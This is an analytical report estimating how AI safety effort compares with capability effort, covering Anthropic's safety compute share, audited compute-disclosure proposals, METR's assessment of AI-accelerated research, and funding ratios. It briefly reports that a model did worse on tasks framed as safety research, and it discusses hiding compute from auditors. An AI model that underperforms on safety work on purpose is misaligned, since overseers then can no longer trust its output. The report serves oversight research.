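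Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety research, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Anthropic calls this figure conservative for two reasons. It included work that advances both safety and capability in the total but didn't count it as safety, and it left out the compute that runs its safety classifiers, which are programs that screen Claude's conversations for dangerous requests and answers.

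News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 gives it as safety's share of the compute used in research that AI itself carries out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives it as the share of all research compute that went to this AI-driven research. The first reading comes from the more detailed report and is probably right. If so, AI-driven research used at most half of Anthropic's research compute, because 12 percent of any larger share would exceed the 6 percent of research compute that safety received in total.

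Anthropic also warns that safety research usually needs less compute than training the most advanced models, so safety's share of compute doesn't measure its share of overall effort. If 10 percent of a company's researchers work on safety and use 6 percent of its research compute, the ratio of safety to capability effort is 0.11 in people and 0.06 in compute. Greenblatt's formula for combining staff and compute gives 0.09. The formula may not apply to safety research, though, because its weights describe progress in AI software, and staff should count for more in a field that relies less on compute.

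Nobody outside Anthropic had checked the estimate when the company released it. Anthropic describes its measures as prototypes, and IT之家 notes that comparing companies would require a common method and independent verification.

No comparable figure appears to exist for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the leading Chinese companies. Epoch AI has estimated how much of OpenAI's compute goes to research, but not how much of that goes to safety.

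Applying Anthropic's 6 percent to other companies would be a guess, and the figure is probably too high for some of them. The two or three safety staff that Olson counted at xAI are unlikely to use 6 percent of a large company's research compute. OpenAI's research compute cost roughly $8.2 billion in 2025, so a 6 percent share would be about $490 million and a 1 percent share about $80 million.

### What 6 percent is worth in dollars

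Going by Downing's report, Anthropic spent about $4.5 billion to $6 billion, or slightly more, of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 on research. Six percent of that research spending is $270 million to $360 million in six months, or $540 million to $720 million a year.

This calculation assumes that one week in July was typical of the six months before it, and that the company defined research the same way in its stock market filing and its safety estimate. It also assumes that an hour of chip time costs the same for safety work as for other research. If safety researchers mostly use older, cheaper chips, the dollar figure is too high.

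In McAleese's 2023 estimate, all the companies together spent $32 million a year on safety. Anthropic's safety compute alone cost 17 to 23 times as much, on an annualized basis, in the first half of 2026. Most of that difference comes from McAleese counting the cost of the companies' safety staff but little of their compute, not from growth.

McAleese's estimate of $15 million for Anthropic's entire safety team in 2023 leaves out compute. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute that year, according to You's figures. If 60 percent of that went to research, as in 2025, and 6 percent of the research part went to safety, Anthropic's safety compute cost about $16 million. Adding this rough estimate would roughly double McAleese's figure.

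Leaving out compute matters much more by 2026. Olson's column implies that Anthropic and DeepMind together have about 170 safety staff. Anthropic alone has fewer, so its safety compute costs more than $3 million a year per safety employee. Estimates that multiply staff by salary therefore probably miss more than half of what Anthropic spends on safety. Anthropic's safety compute alone costs at least as much as the $541 million that nine outside funders gave to the whole AI safety field in 2025.

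### Why one week gives no growth rate

A growth rate needs measurements from at least two dates, and Anthropic has released only one. With a second, the calculation would be simple:

growth in safety compute = growth in research compute × (safety share now / safety share before)

where each growth figure is a yearly multiple. The table assumes that Anthropic's research compute quadrupled in the year to July 2026, in line with its total spending on compute, and tries three safety shares for July 2025. Capability compute here means all research compute that Anthropic doesn't count as safety.

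| Safety share in July 2025 (assumed) | Safety compute grew | Capability compute grew | Growth gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8-fold | 3.9-fold | +412 points |
| 6% | 4-fold | 4-fold | 0 |
| 12% | 2-fold | 4.3-fold | −227 points |

All three histories end with safety's share of compute at 6 percent. Whether the growth gap is positive or negative depends only on whether that share rose or fell, so knowing total compute growth more precisely wouldn't reveal the gap's sign.

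OpenAI's 20 percent from 2023 can't serve as the earlier measurement for the 6 percent from 2026. The 20 percent was an unfulfilled promise about all compute, while the 6 percent is another company's estimate for research compute. The decline of 33 percent a year between them is therefore meaningless.

Comparing two single weeks from the same company could also mislead. Suppose safety research uses 6 units of compute every week, while capability research uses 54 units in an ordinary week and 94 during a large training run. Safety's share is then 10 percent in an ordinary week and 6 percent during the run. Someone who measured a week during the run and an ordinary week a year later would find that the share had risen by two thirds, even though safety research had not changed. Averaging over several months would mostly remove this problem.

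One-time events may also change the safety share. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if companies agree to slow down together. Such an agreement could raise the safety share sharply in its first year but hardly at all in its second.

### Logging, publishing and auditing compute use

A usable series would require companies to sort their compute by the same rules, again and again, and let outsiders check the result. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to do this. They work at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, and they released the proposal in November 2026. It has four steps:

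1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the chip-hours used, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log also includes the code and data, and links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started.
2. The company converts its different chips to a common unit, such as H100 equivalents. People and AI systems then sort the jobs into capability and non-capability work, and the company estimates separately how much compute sat idle.
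3. The company publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an account of its method and likely errors. It also describes a sample of its non-capability projects, for example 30, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false statements are penalized. They suggest starting with the safety framework that large developers must publish under the California law SB 53, and later moving to financial reports or a dedicated regulation.

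Two imaginary disclosures illustrate the result, one from a company developing AI at full speed and one from a company that has shifted compute away from capability research.

| Use of compute (illustration) | Full speed | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capability research | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
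| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The columns add up to slightly less than 100 because customer traffic that the company later trains on is listed separately, and Dean and Larsen count it as capability. None of the shares was measured. In a blog post presenting the same proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) call the full-speed version an example and say they are not very confident in any given detail of the plan.

In the full-speed example, non-capability work receives 4 percent of all compute, which is 5.9 percent of research compute. That is almost the same as the 6 percent measured for Anthropic, but the example is invented, so it can't confirm the measurement. Non-capability research also differs from safety research, because it can include product work that makes no model more capable and it excludes safety work that makes models more capable.

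The proposal aims to slow AI development. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capability work at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Capping capability work's share of compute doesn't necessarily reduce the amount it gets. If a company moved from the first column to the second over a year in which its total compute quadrupled, capability research would get 19 percent more compute than before, and non-capability research would get 11 times as much. After the shift, both would grow at the same rate as total compute, and the growth gap would return to zero.

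Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any plan to slow AI development needs audited figures on how companies allocate their compute. Even a rule that only delayed training runs would fail if a company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Auditors would therefore have to check both how the company uses its known compute and that it has no other compute. The second check also matters for measurement, because hidden compute used for capability work would make the safety share look too high.

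Lifland considers publishing the figures desirable but not essential, since auditors could enforce a limit using confidential ones. People who build race models, however, need the figures to be public.

An audit accurate enough to enforce a limit may be too inaccurate to measure growth in safety effort. Dean and Larsen think additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. If they mean 6 percent of a company's compute, an auditor could easily tell a company at 64 percent capability research from one at 19 percent. But the same error would be larger than the 4 percent that non-capability research receives in the full-speed example.

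As a first step toward outside checks, Anthropic plans to place independent evaluators from several organisations inside the company. They would have access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams and would monitor measures such as the compute shares. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company has begun working with such evaluators, and proposes writing them into American law along with testing and auditing. If the evaluators check the July estimate and later repeat it, race models could use the first verified growth rate for safety compute at a leading company.

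### Work that serves both safety and capability

Each of these shares depends on how the company classifies work that serves both safety and capability, such as alignment training. Dean and Larsen count compute as capability if it has any positive effect on capability, even if it also improves safety.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition under which a limit on capability work would still slow AI progress when companies relabel their work to escape it. They would rather classify harmless work as capability than let real capability work pass as something else. The safest definition would count everything an AI company does as capability, but a limit would then also restrict safety research, so they make exceptions for narrowly defined safety work and product development.

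That is sensible for a limit, but it gives a biased measure of safety effort, because all the errors it tolerates make the safety share look smaller. Westover and Sheffield say that their definition isn't meant to measure precisely what improves capability. They also treat work that needs little compute as negligible. This does no harm when the aim is to limit compute, but much safety research may need little compute.

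Applying Dean and Larsen's rule would probably change Anthropic's 6 percent safety share very little, since Anthropic already excludes mixed work from safety. If their rule is stricter than Anthropic's, the share would fall, for example to 4.5 percent if a quarter of the work Anthropic counts as safety has some small benefit for capability.

The safety share could rise much further if it included work that serves both safety and capability. Anthropic hasn't said how much of its research compute goes to such work, so the table shows three possibilities.

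| Research compute that serves both ends (assumed) | Safety share if none of it counts as safety | If half counts | If all counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 8.5% | 11% |
| 10% | 6% | 11% | 16% |
| 20% | 6% | 16% | 26% |

Anthropic's safety share would reach 20 percent only if mixed work used 14 percent of research compute and all of that work counted as safety. This is possible, since about a fifth of the safety papers at the leading conferences are on alignment training, and training tends to need more compute than testing a finished model. But counting all mixed work as safety is as one-sided as counting none of it, and splitting it in half is arbitrary, so a race model should use a range. If mixed work uses 10 percent of research compute, the ratio of safety to capability effort is between 0.06 (counting none of it as safety) and 0.19 (counting all of it).

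The way a company counts mixed work also affects measured growth. Suppose pure safety work stays at 6 percent of research compute while mixed work rises from 5 to 10 percent in a year. The safety share stays flat if mixed work counts as capability, but rises from 8.5 to 11 percent if half of it counts as safety. In the second case, safety compute grows 29 percent faster than research compute as a whole. A company that changed its counting rule between two disclosures could report a bigger jump without changing how it uses its compute. With mixed work at 10 percent, switching from counting none of it as safety to counting all of it raises the share from 6 to 16 percent.

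In a race model, safety classifiers should lower the hazard rate instead of adding to research input. They reduce harm today, but running them adds little to knowledge of how to make AI safe, and their compute use rises with the number of customers. Counting them as research input could also change the totals substantially. Between half and two thirds of Anthropic's compute goes to research, so 6 percent of research compute is 3 to 4 percent of all its compute. If classifiers used another 4 percent, as in Dean and Larsen's full-speed example, including them would roughly double the compute that Anthropic devotes to safety.

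Publishing a random sample of projects would help outsiders detect misclassified work. If capability work makes up 10 percent of the compute that a company labels non-capability, a sample of 30 projects drawn in proportion to compute has a 96 percent chance of including at least one capability project. If it makes up 2 percent, the chance is 45 percent for one report but nearly 100 percent over a year of fortnightly reports. These odds assume that readers can recognise capability work from the company's description.

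## Research done by AI systems and how it changes both sides' effort

A headcount treats each researcher as one unit of research labour. That was a fair approximation until about 2025. AI systems now write code, run experiments and choose some of the next steps, so the same number of people can do much more research than before. If uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies what a researcher gets done, then

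growth in research labour = (1 + growth in headcount) × (uplift now / uplift before) − 1

If a company's research staff grows by 50 percent in a year while uplift rises from 1.5 to 3, its research labour triples. That is growth of 200 percent, but a headcount would show only 50 percent. A race model that measures effort in people therefore also needs an estimate of uplift on each side, and those estimates are much rougher than the headcounts.

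### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development (R&D) in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to IT之家, the estimate uses a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the work that Anthropic measured, but reached AL5 on none of it.

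Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. Claude was therefore rating its own contribution, and if the ratings are too high by a constant factor, the estimated level of automation is wrong but the rise since February is roughly right.

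A reader of Redwood Research's blog raised a different objection to measures of this type: having AI changes what work a company does. An engineer who would never have built ten versions of a chart by hand may ask Claude for all ten. That raises the share of work that AI does but hardly speeds up the research.

Even an accurate share is not enough to calculate uplift. Suppose the percentages measure the time the work would take without AI, and that work led by Claude takes no human time. If nothing else gets faster, people need 74 percent of the original time, an uplift of 1.35. If people also work twice as fast on the 64 percent where AI collaborates, they need 42 percent of the original time, an uplift of 2.4. If they work five times as fast on that portion, uplift is 4.4.

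A model also can't compound the rise from 1 to 26 percent, because another six months of 26-fold growth would have Claude leading 676 percent of the work. A logistic curve, which levels off at 100 percent, drawn through the same two figures reaches 92 percent in February 2027. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a slower extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of the year. With so few months of data, neither forecast deserves much confidence.

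### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Another approach is to measure how fast the models improve instead of measuring labour. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside attempt. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

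Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks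 less than other companies.

According to Mowshowitz, adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, while someone who looked only at public models could see an unchanged pace apart from a single jump at the model called Mythos. The difference matters for a race model because a jump puts capability ahead by a fixed amount, while a faster pace puts it further ahead every year.

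Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose that its conclusions depended on redacted material, and it published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not be conclusive either.

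METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80 percent, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. Its reasons for the figure are redacted. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to 1.72. METR thinks other factors also contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation.

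Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, are another possible cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to these models. But the first reasoning models came out in late 2024, well inside METR's baseline period, so they don't easily explain why progress sped up again a year later.

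Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in a public document in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

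By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One new model scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more compute and organisational investment. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

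The two companies use different indexes, and no outsider has examined DeepMind's the way METR examined Anthropic's. Anthropic may have automated more of its research, or DeepMind's speed-up may have come after the period its October report covers. Either way, anyone building a race model of the whole industry shouldn't assume that every company has doubled its pace.

### Combining labour and compute

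A doubling of progress requires far more than a doubling of research labour, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Greenblatt's function for combining the two comes from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

speed of software research = labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour and research compute are each measured as a multiple of a starting level. If labour doubles and compute stays fixed, research goes 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as fast. If both double, it goes 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2 times as fast. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, with either labour or compute having the larger one.

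| Change | 0.55 labour, 0.45 compute | 0.7 labour, 0.3 compute | 0.3 labour, 0.7 compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour doubles | 1.46 | 1.62 | 1.23 |
| Compute doubles | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.62 |
| Both double | 2 | 2 | 2 |

These figures describe the pace at one moment, before ideas get harder to find. The function replaces I^λ in the research equation.

Labour in this function measures how fast everyone at the company works. A value of 4 means that they do everything four times as fast, including thinking and holding meetings, which achieves much more than quadrupling the staff. The formula for growth in research labour multiplies headcount by uplift, so it undervalues uplift compared with hiring.

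Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better software and one third to larger training runs. A labour speed-up of 4 makes software research about 2.15 times as fast, but AI progress as a whole only about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace takes a labour speed-up of about 5.3.

Other people's assumptions give very different answers to the same question.

| Estimate | Labour speed-up needed to double AI progress |
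|---|---|
| Greenblatt's function, labour exponent 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Greenblatt's function, labour exponent 0.55 | 5.3 |
| AI Futures Project's model, according to Greenblatt | about 8 |
| Cotra | 4 to 9 at first, perhaps 10 by now |
| Greenblatt's function, labour exponent 0.3 | 21 |
| Anthropic, describing Mythos Preview | about 40 |

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so the labour speed-up must be the square of the software speed-up. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment. Her figure of 10 allows for diminishing returns, because after months of faster progress researchers have used up more of the easy ideas and need more uplift to hold the new pace. Anthropic's figure of 40 combines a staff survey, which found a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, with the company's statement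 that doubling progress would take roughly ten times that gain. Greenblatt doubts both numbers. His own guess for the speed-up from Mythos Preview was about 1.55, which by his function makes overall AI progress only 18 percent faster.

### Measuring uplift directly

Experiments that might settle such a wide disagreement are getting harder to run. METR's first trial, with data from early 2025, found that experienced programmers took 20 percent longer when they used AI. METR started a second trial that August but judged its results unreliable. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who benefit most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured uplift too low.

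One way around the problem is to compare two AI models rather than comparing AI with no AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both Anthropic models, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, and because everyone had AI, it measured the gain from one model to the next, not the total gain from using AI.

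Code output gives another estimate of the speed-up. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) reasoned that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, eight times the code means a speed-up of 8^0.5, or 2.83. By the third quarter of 2026, daily code per engineer had passed 45 times its 2024 level, according to Infobae's report on Anthropic's stock market filing, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The same formula then gives 6.7, which is within Cotra's range. Kwa's calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI wrote most of the code, which becomes less believable as the multiple grows. Cotra reports that Anthropic staff informally put their uplift at about 12, but the programmers in METR's first trial also believed, wrongly, that AI had made them faster.

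### How much of the speed-up is compute

Tadepalli applied Greenblatt's function to METR's result and concluded that AI deserves less than half of the credit. A company whose researchers become K times as productive has good reason to give them K times as much compute, since a shortage of chips would otherwise delay work on their ideas. Research then goes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast, with labour contributing 55 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale and compute 45 percent. Splitting METR's 80 percent in those proportions gives 44 percent for AI and 36 percent for the additional compute.

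METR's confidence about training compute doesn't settle this, because experiments use different compute from the training runs that produce finished models. A better objection is that compute gets more expensive as a company buys more of it, so Anthropic would have added less than K times as much. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that AI's share reaches 80 percent only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Chip rental prices rose by about 30 percent in 2026, while Anthropic's compute spending far more than doubled. This supports Tadepalli, although the cost of compute also includes the sales a company loses when it moves chips from customers to research.

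Anthropic's spending allows a rough check. Its compute bill grew 2.7-fold in 2025 and then almost fivefold a year. If research compute followed the bill, it was about 1.85 times as large after a year as it would have been at the earlier growth rate. That would make software research 1.85^0.45 = 1.32 times as fast. By Greenblatt's function, METR's figure of 1.9 for overall progress implies software research about 2.35 times as fast, so compute explains about a third of the gain on a logarithmic scale, close to Tadepalli's 36 percent. But the bill grew almost sixfold in 2024, and part of that year falls in METR's baseline period. Compared with 2024, compute growth had not accelerated.

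METR may have credited AI with the effects of the added compute, reasoning that the compute was worth buying only because AI had made researchers faster. That is defensible, but a race model that already includes research compute would then count those effects twice, so it should use the smaller share for AI. It should also separate the chips that run AI researchers from the chips that run their experiments, because the first group is already counted as labour.

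### Whether AI helps safety as much

If AI speeds up all researchers equally, safety research may gain more than capability research. Safety work usually needs less compute, so its labour exponent should be larger. With a labour exponent of 0.7 for safety and 0.55 for capability, a fivefold labour speed-up and no additional compute make safety research 3.1 times as fast and capability research 2.4 times as fast. Safety research would keep pace even if its researchers became only 3.5 times as fast while capability researchers became five times as fast. The advantage disappears if compute for both also grows fivefold, because both kinds of research then become five times as fast.

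There is some evidence that AI is useful for safety work, much of which consists of writing code and running experiments, as in capability research. A researcher at the safety evaluator METR (2026) studied 5,305 transcripts of seven colleagues using Claude to write code in January 2026. The researcher used a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, but they cover only tasks people chose to use Claude for. According to Winsome Marketing's summary of an Anthropic essay, Claude also carried out an open-ended safety research project in April 2026, proposing hypotheses and running experiments without step-by-step instructions.

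The case against equal gains is that AI does best where a computer can check the answer. A training method either reduces the compute needed to reach a given score or it doesn't, so an AI system can try hundreds of variations and keep the best. The same summary reports that Mythos Preview made a program run 52 times as fast in one such task, while a skilled person achieves about a fourfold speedup in four to eight hours. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that by March 2026 public models had a 50% chance of completing easily checked software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. No comparable score exists for whether a model would behave well in an untested situation, or whether an explanation of its inner workings is true. An AI system can give a convincing but wrong answer to such questions, and someone then has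 to find the mistake.

If people must still do a share h of the work at their old speed, and AI makes the rest s times as fast, researchers work 1/(h + (1 − h)/s) times as fast overall. The table uses s = 10 and keeps compute fixed.

| Work people must still do | Labour speed-up | Research speed-up, labour exponent 0.55 | Research speed-up, labour exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
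| 19% | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

If people must still do 10 percent of capability work, AI makes capability research 2.5 times as fast. Safety research has a larger labour exponent, so it speeds up at least as much if people must do no more than 19 percent of the work. If they must do 30 percent, it speeds up less than capability research. Better AI widens this gap because the labour speed-up cannot exceed 1/h, where h is the share of work people must do. In this example, the limit is 10 for capability work and 3.3 for safety work at 30 percent.

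Nobody has measured h for either side. Some safety work is easy to check, such as finding prompts that make a model break its rules, or catching a flaw that researchers have planted. Choosing which capability experiments deserve a large training run takes judgement that no automatic score provides. AI is improving at judgement too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choices matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Safety and capability work probably differ in h today, but the difference may shrink as AI judgement improves. A change would be hard to detect, because the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve, according to *AI R&D-relevant model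 capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

Safety researchers may also need to check AI's work because a model may do worse on a task when it is framed as safety research, even if the task is no harder. OpenAI reported this about one of its models in November 2026.

Access to the best models is also uneven. Researchers at AI companies can use models that the public can't, while many safety researchers work at non-profits and universities. In METR's trial, people with the older model needed 1.8 times as long to reach the same result, which suggests how much delayed access could slow safety work. A safety group that was always that far behind would have a lower uplift even if its work were as easy to automate as capability work.

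Anthropic hasn't published separate automation ratings for safety and capability work, but its compute figures may help compare them. If IT之家 is right that safety takes 12 percent of the compute in AI-driven research, compared with 6 percent of all research compute, then AI drives a larger share of safety research than of other research. For example, if AI-driven work used a quarter of all research compute, it would account for half of the safety compute and only 23 percent of the rest. That would count against the view that safety is harder to automate, at least for work that uses a lot of compute. EconoTimes instead reads the 12 percent as the AI-driven share of all research compute, in which case the figure isn't about safety. Even if IT之家 is right, the figure measures how much compute AI-driven safety work uses, not the quality of the results.

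A lower uplift for safety affects the growth gap only while the difference between the two uplifts is changing. Suppose headcounts grow by 40 percent on both sides in a year, while uplift rises from 1.5 to 5 for capability researchers and from 1.5 to 3 for safety researchers. The growth gap in headcount is zero, but labour, which is headcount times uplift, grows by 367 percent for capability and 180 percent for safety, a gap of minus 187 percentage points. If both uplifts then stay the same, the gap returns to zero the next year, but the ratio of safety to capability labour remains 40 percent below its starting level. If safety researchers instead reach an uplift of 5 that next year, safety labour grows by 133 percent against 40 percent for capability, and the ratio returns to its starting level, although capability research has had the extra labour in the meantime.

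## Whether safety effort or capability effort is growing faster

The published estimates don't establish whether safety effort or capability effort is growing faster. Across the whole field, the gap in headcount growth is somewhere between minus 24 and plus 10 percentage points a year. The gap in funding growth changes sign if one uncertain input changes slightly. Nobody has measured how fast the computing power used for safety is growing.

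### The estimates in one table

Each row compares the two sides in the same unit. The ratios are of safety effort to capability effort.

| What is compared | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio | Safety growth per year | Capability growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, whole field | Unknown | Unknown | 16% to 40% | 30% to 40% |
| People, leading companies | 1 to 64 | 1 to 14 | Unknown | 50% to 100% |
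| People, judged by their papers | 1 to 49 | 1 to 11 | 33% to 149% | 32% to 33% |
| Money, 2024 to 2025 | 1 to 48 | 1 to 18 | 113% | 96% to 150% |
| Money, 2025 to 2026 | 1 to 44 | 1 to 37 | 145% to 229% | 181% to 242% |
| Research compute | 1 to 16 | 1 to 5 | Unknown | 150% to 420% |

The company ratios use McAleese's count of 85 safety researchers, Olson's count of 373 safety staff, and a total of about 11,000 employees, half of whom are assumed to do research. If the safety counts are compared with all other employees instead, the ratios are 1 to 128 and 1 to 28. The ratio therefore changes more than fourfold depending on which jobs count as safety jobs, and twofold depending on whether the comparison includes all employees or only those assumed to do research.

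That row has no safety growth rate because nobody has counted the companies' safety staff twice by the same definition. Most people in the field-wide count work elsewhere, so the companies' safety teams may have grown at a very different pace from the field-wide rate of 16 to 40 percent. Using that rate here would make it look certain that safety effort is growing more slowly than capability effort.

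For papers, the lower safety growth rate uses ETO's broad definition and the higher one uses the narrow definition applied to conference papers.

The best new figure for 2025 spending is OpenAI's research and development budget, which was about $19 billion out of total spending of $34 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. Anthropic spent between $4.1 billion and $7 billion on research, so together the two companies spent $23 billion to $26 billion. The $541 million from outside funders is 1/48 of the higher total. The highest ratio, 1 to 18, also counts the companies' own safety compute, at 6 percent of research compute for both. That adds about $740 million, most of which is a guess about OpenAI.

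Grants from the same four funders rose by 113 percent between 2024 and 2025. Whether capability spending rose faster depends on how OpenAI divided its 2024 cloud bill. If 70 percent of the bill went to research, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined spending on research compute rose by 96 percent. If half did, it rose by 150 percent. Both figures assume that Anthropic put 60 percent of its compute into research in each year. Grants and research compute spending grew at the same rate if OpenAI's research share was about 62 percent. Epoch AI's work suggests only that the share was above one half.

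The comparison for 2026 is just as sensitive to the figures used. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic expected to spend nearly $65 billion that year on training and running their models, as Kim (2026) reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. That would be 181 percent more than they spent on compute in 2025, while the nine funders expected to give 229 percent more. But the $65 billion now looks too low. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company alone would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic will spend about $29 billion if its fourth quarter costs as much as its third. The total would then be $79 billion, 242 percent more than in 2025, and the funders' giving would grow 13 percentage points less than compute spending instead of 48 points more.

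The safety figures are commitments, while the capability figures are mostly bills. If Coefficient Giving's grantees spend the money over three years, their spending grew by 121 to 167 percent in 2026, less than either estimate for the companies. On that basis, safety spending outside the companies probably grew more slowly than capability spending in 2026, though the two compute bills also include the cost of serving customers.

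The ratio of safety to capability research compute ranges from 1:16, which is Anthropic's own estimate, to 1:5, which counts all mixed work as safety and assumes it takes a tenth of the total. The lowest growth rate for capability comes from OpenAI's internal forecast that its data-centre capacity will reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI reads that as perhaps 12 gigawatts, in which case capacity would grow 2.5 times a year from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. The highest growth rate is the upper estimate for Anthropic, 5.2 times a year.

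### Where ratios of 1 to 100 and 1 to 10,000 come from

People who write about AI risk quote ratios of safety effort to capability effort from about 1:100 to 1:10,000. An earlier copy of the wiki page *Safety Research & Resources* gave the ratio as "1:10,000 or worse". This cannot be a ratio of people, because the page counts about 1,100 safety researchers. That would mean about 11 million people working on capabilities, a thousand times the staff of the four companies that Olson looked at.

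The comparison is easier to understand as a ratio of money. The table divides three 2025 totals for capability by three 2025 totals for safety.

| Safety total, 2025 | Research at OpenAI and Anthropic ($23 billion) | All spending by the two ($44 billion) | Investment by the largest cloud companies ($410 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants ($157 million) | 1 to 150 | 1 to 280 | 1 to 2,600 |
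| Nine outside funders ($541 million) | 1 to 43 | 1 to 81 | 1 to 760 |
| Nine funders plus the two companies' own safety compute ($1.28 billion) | 1 to 18 | 1 to 34 | 1 to 320 |

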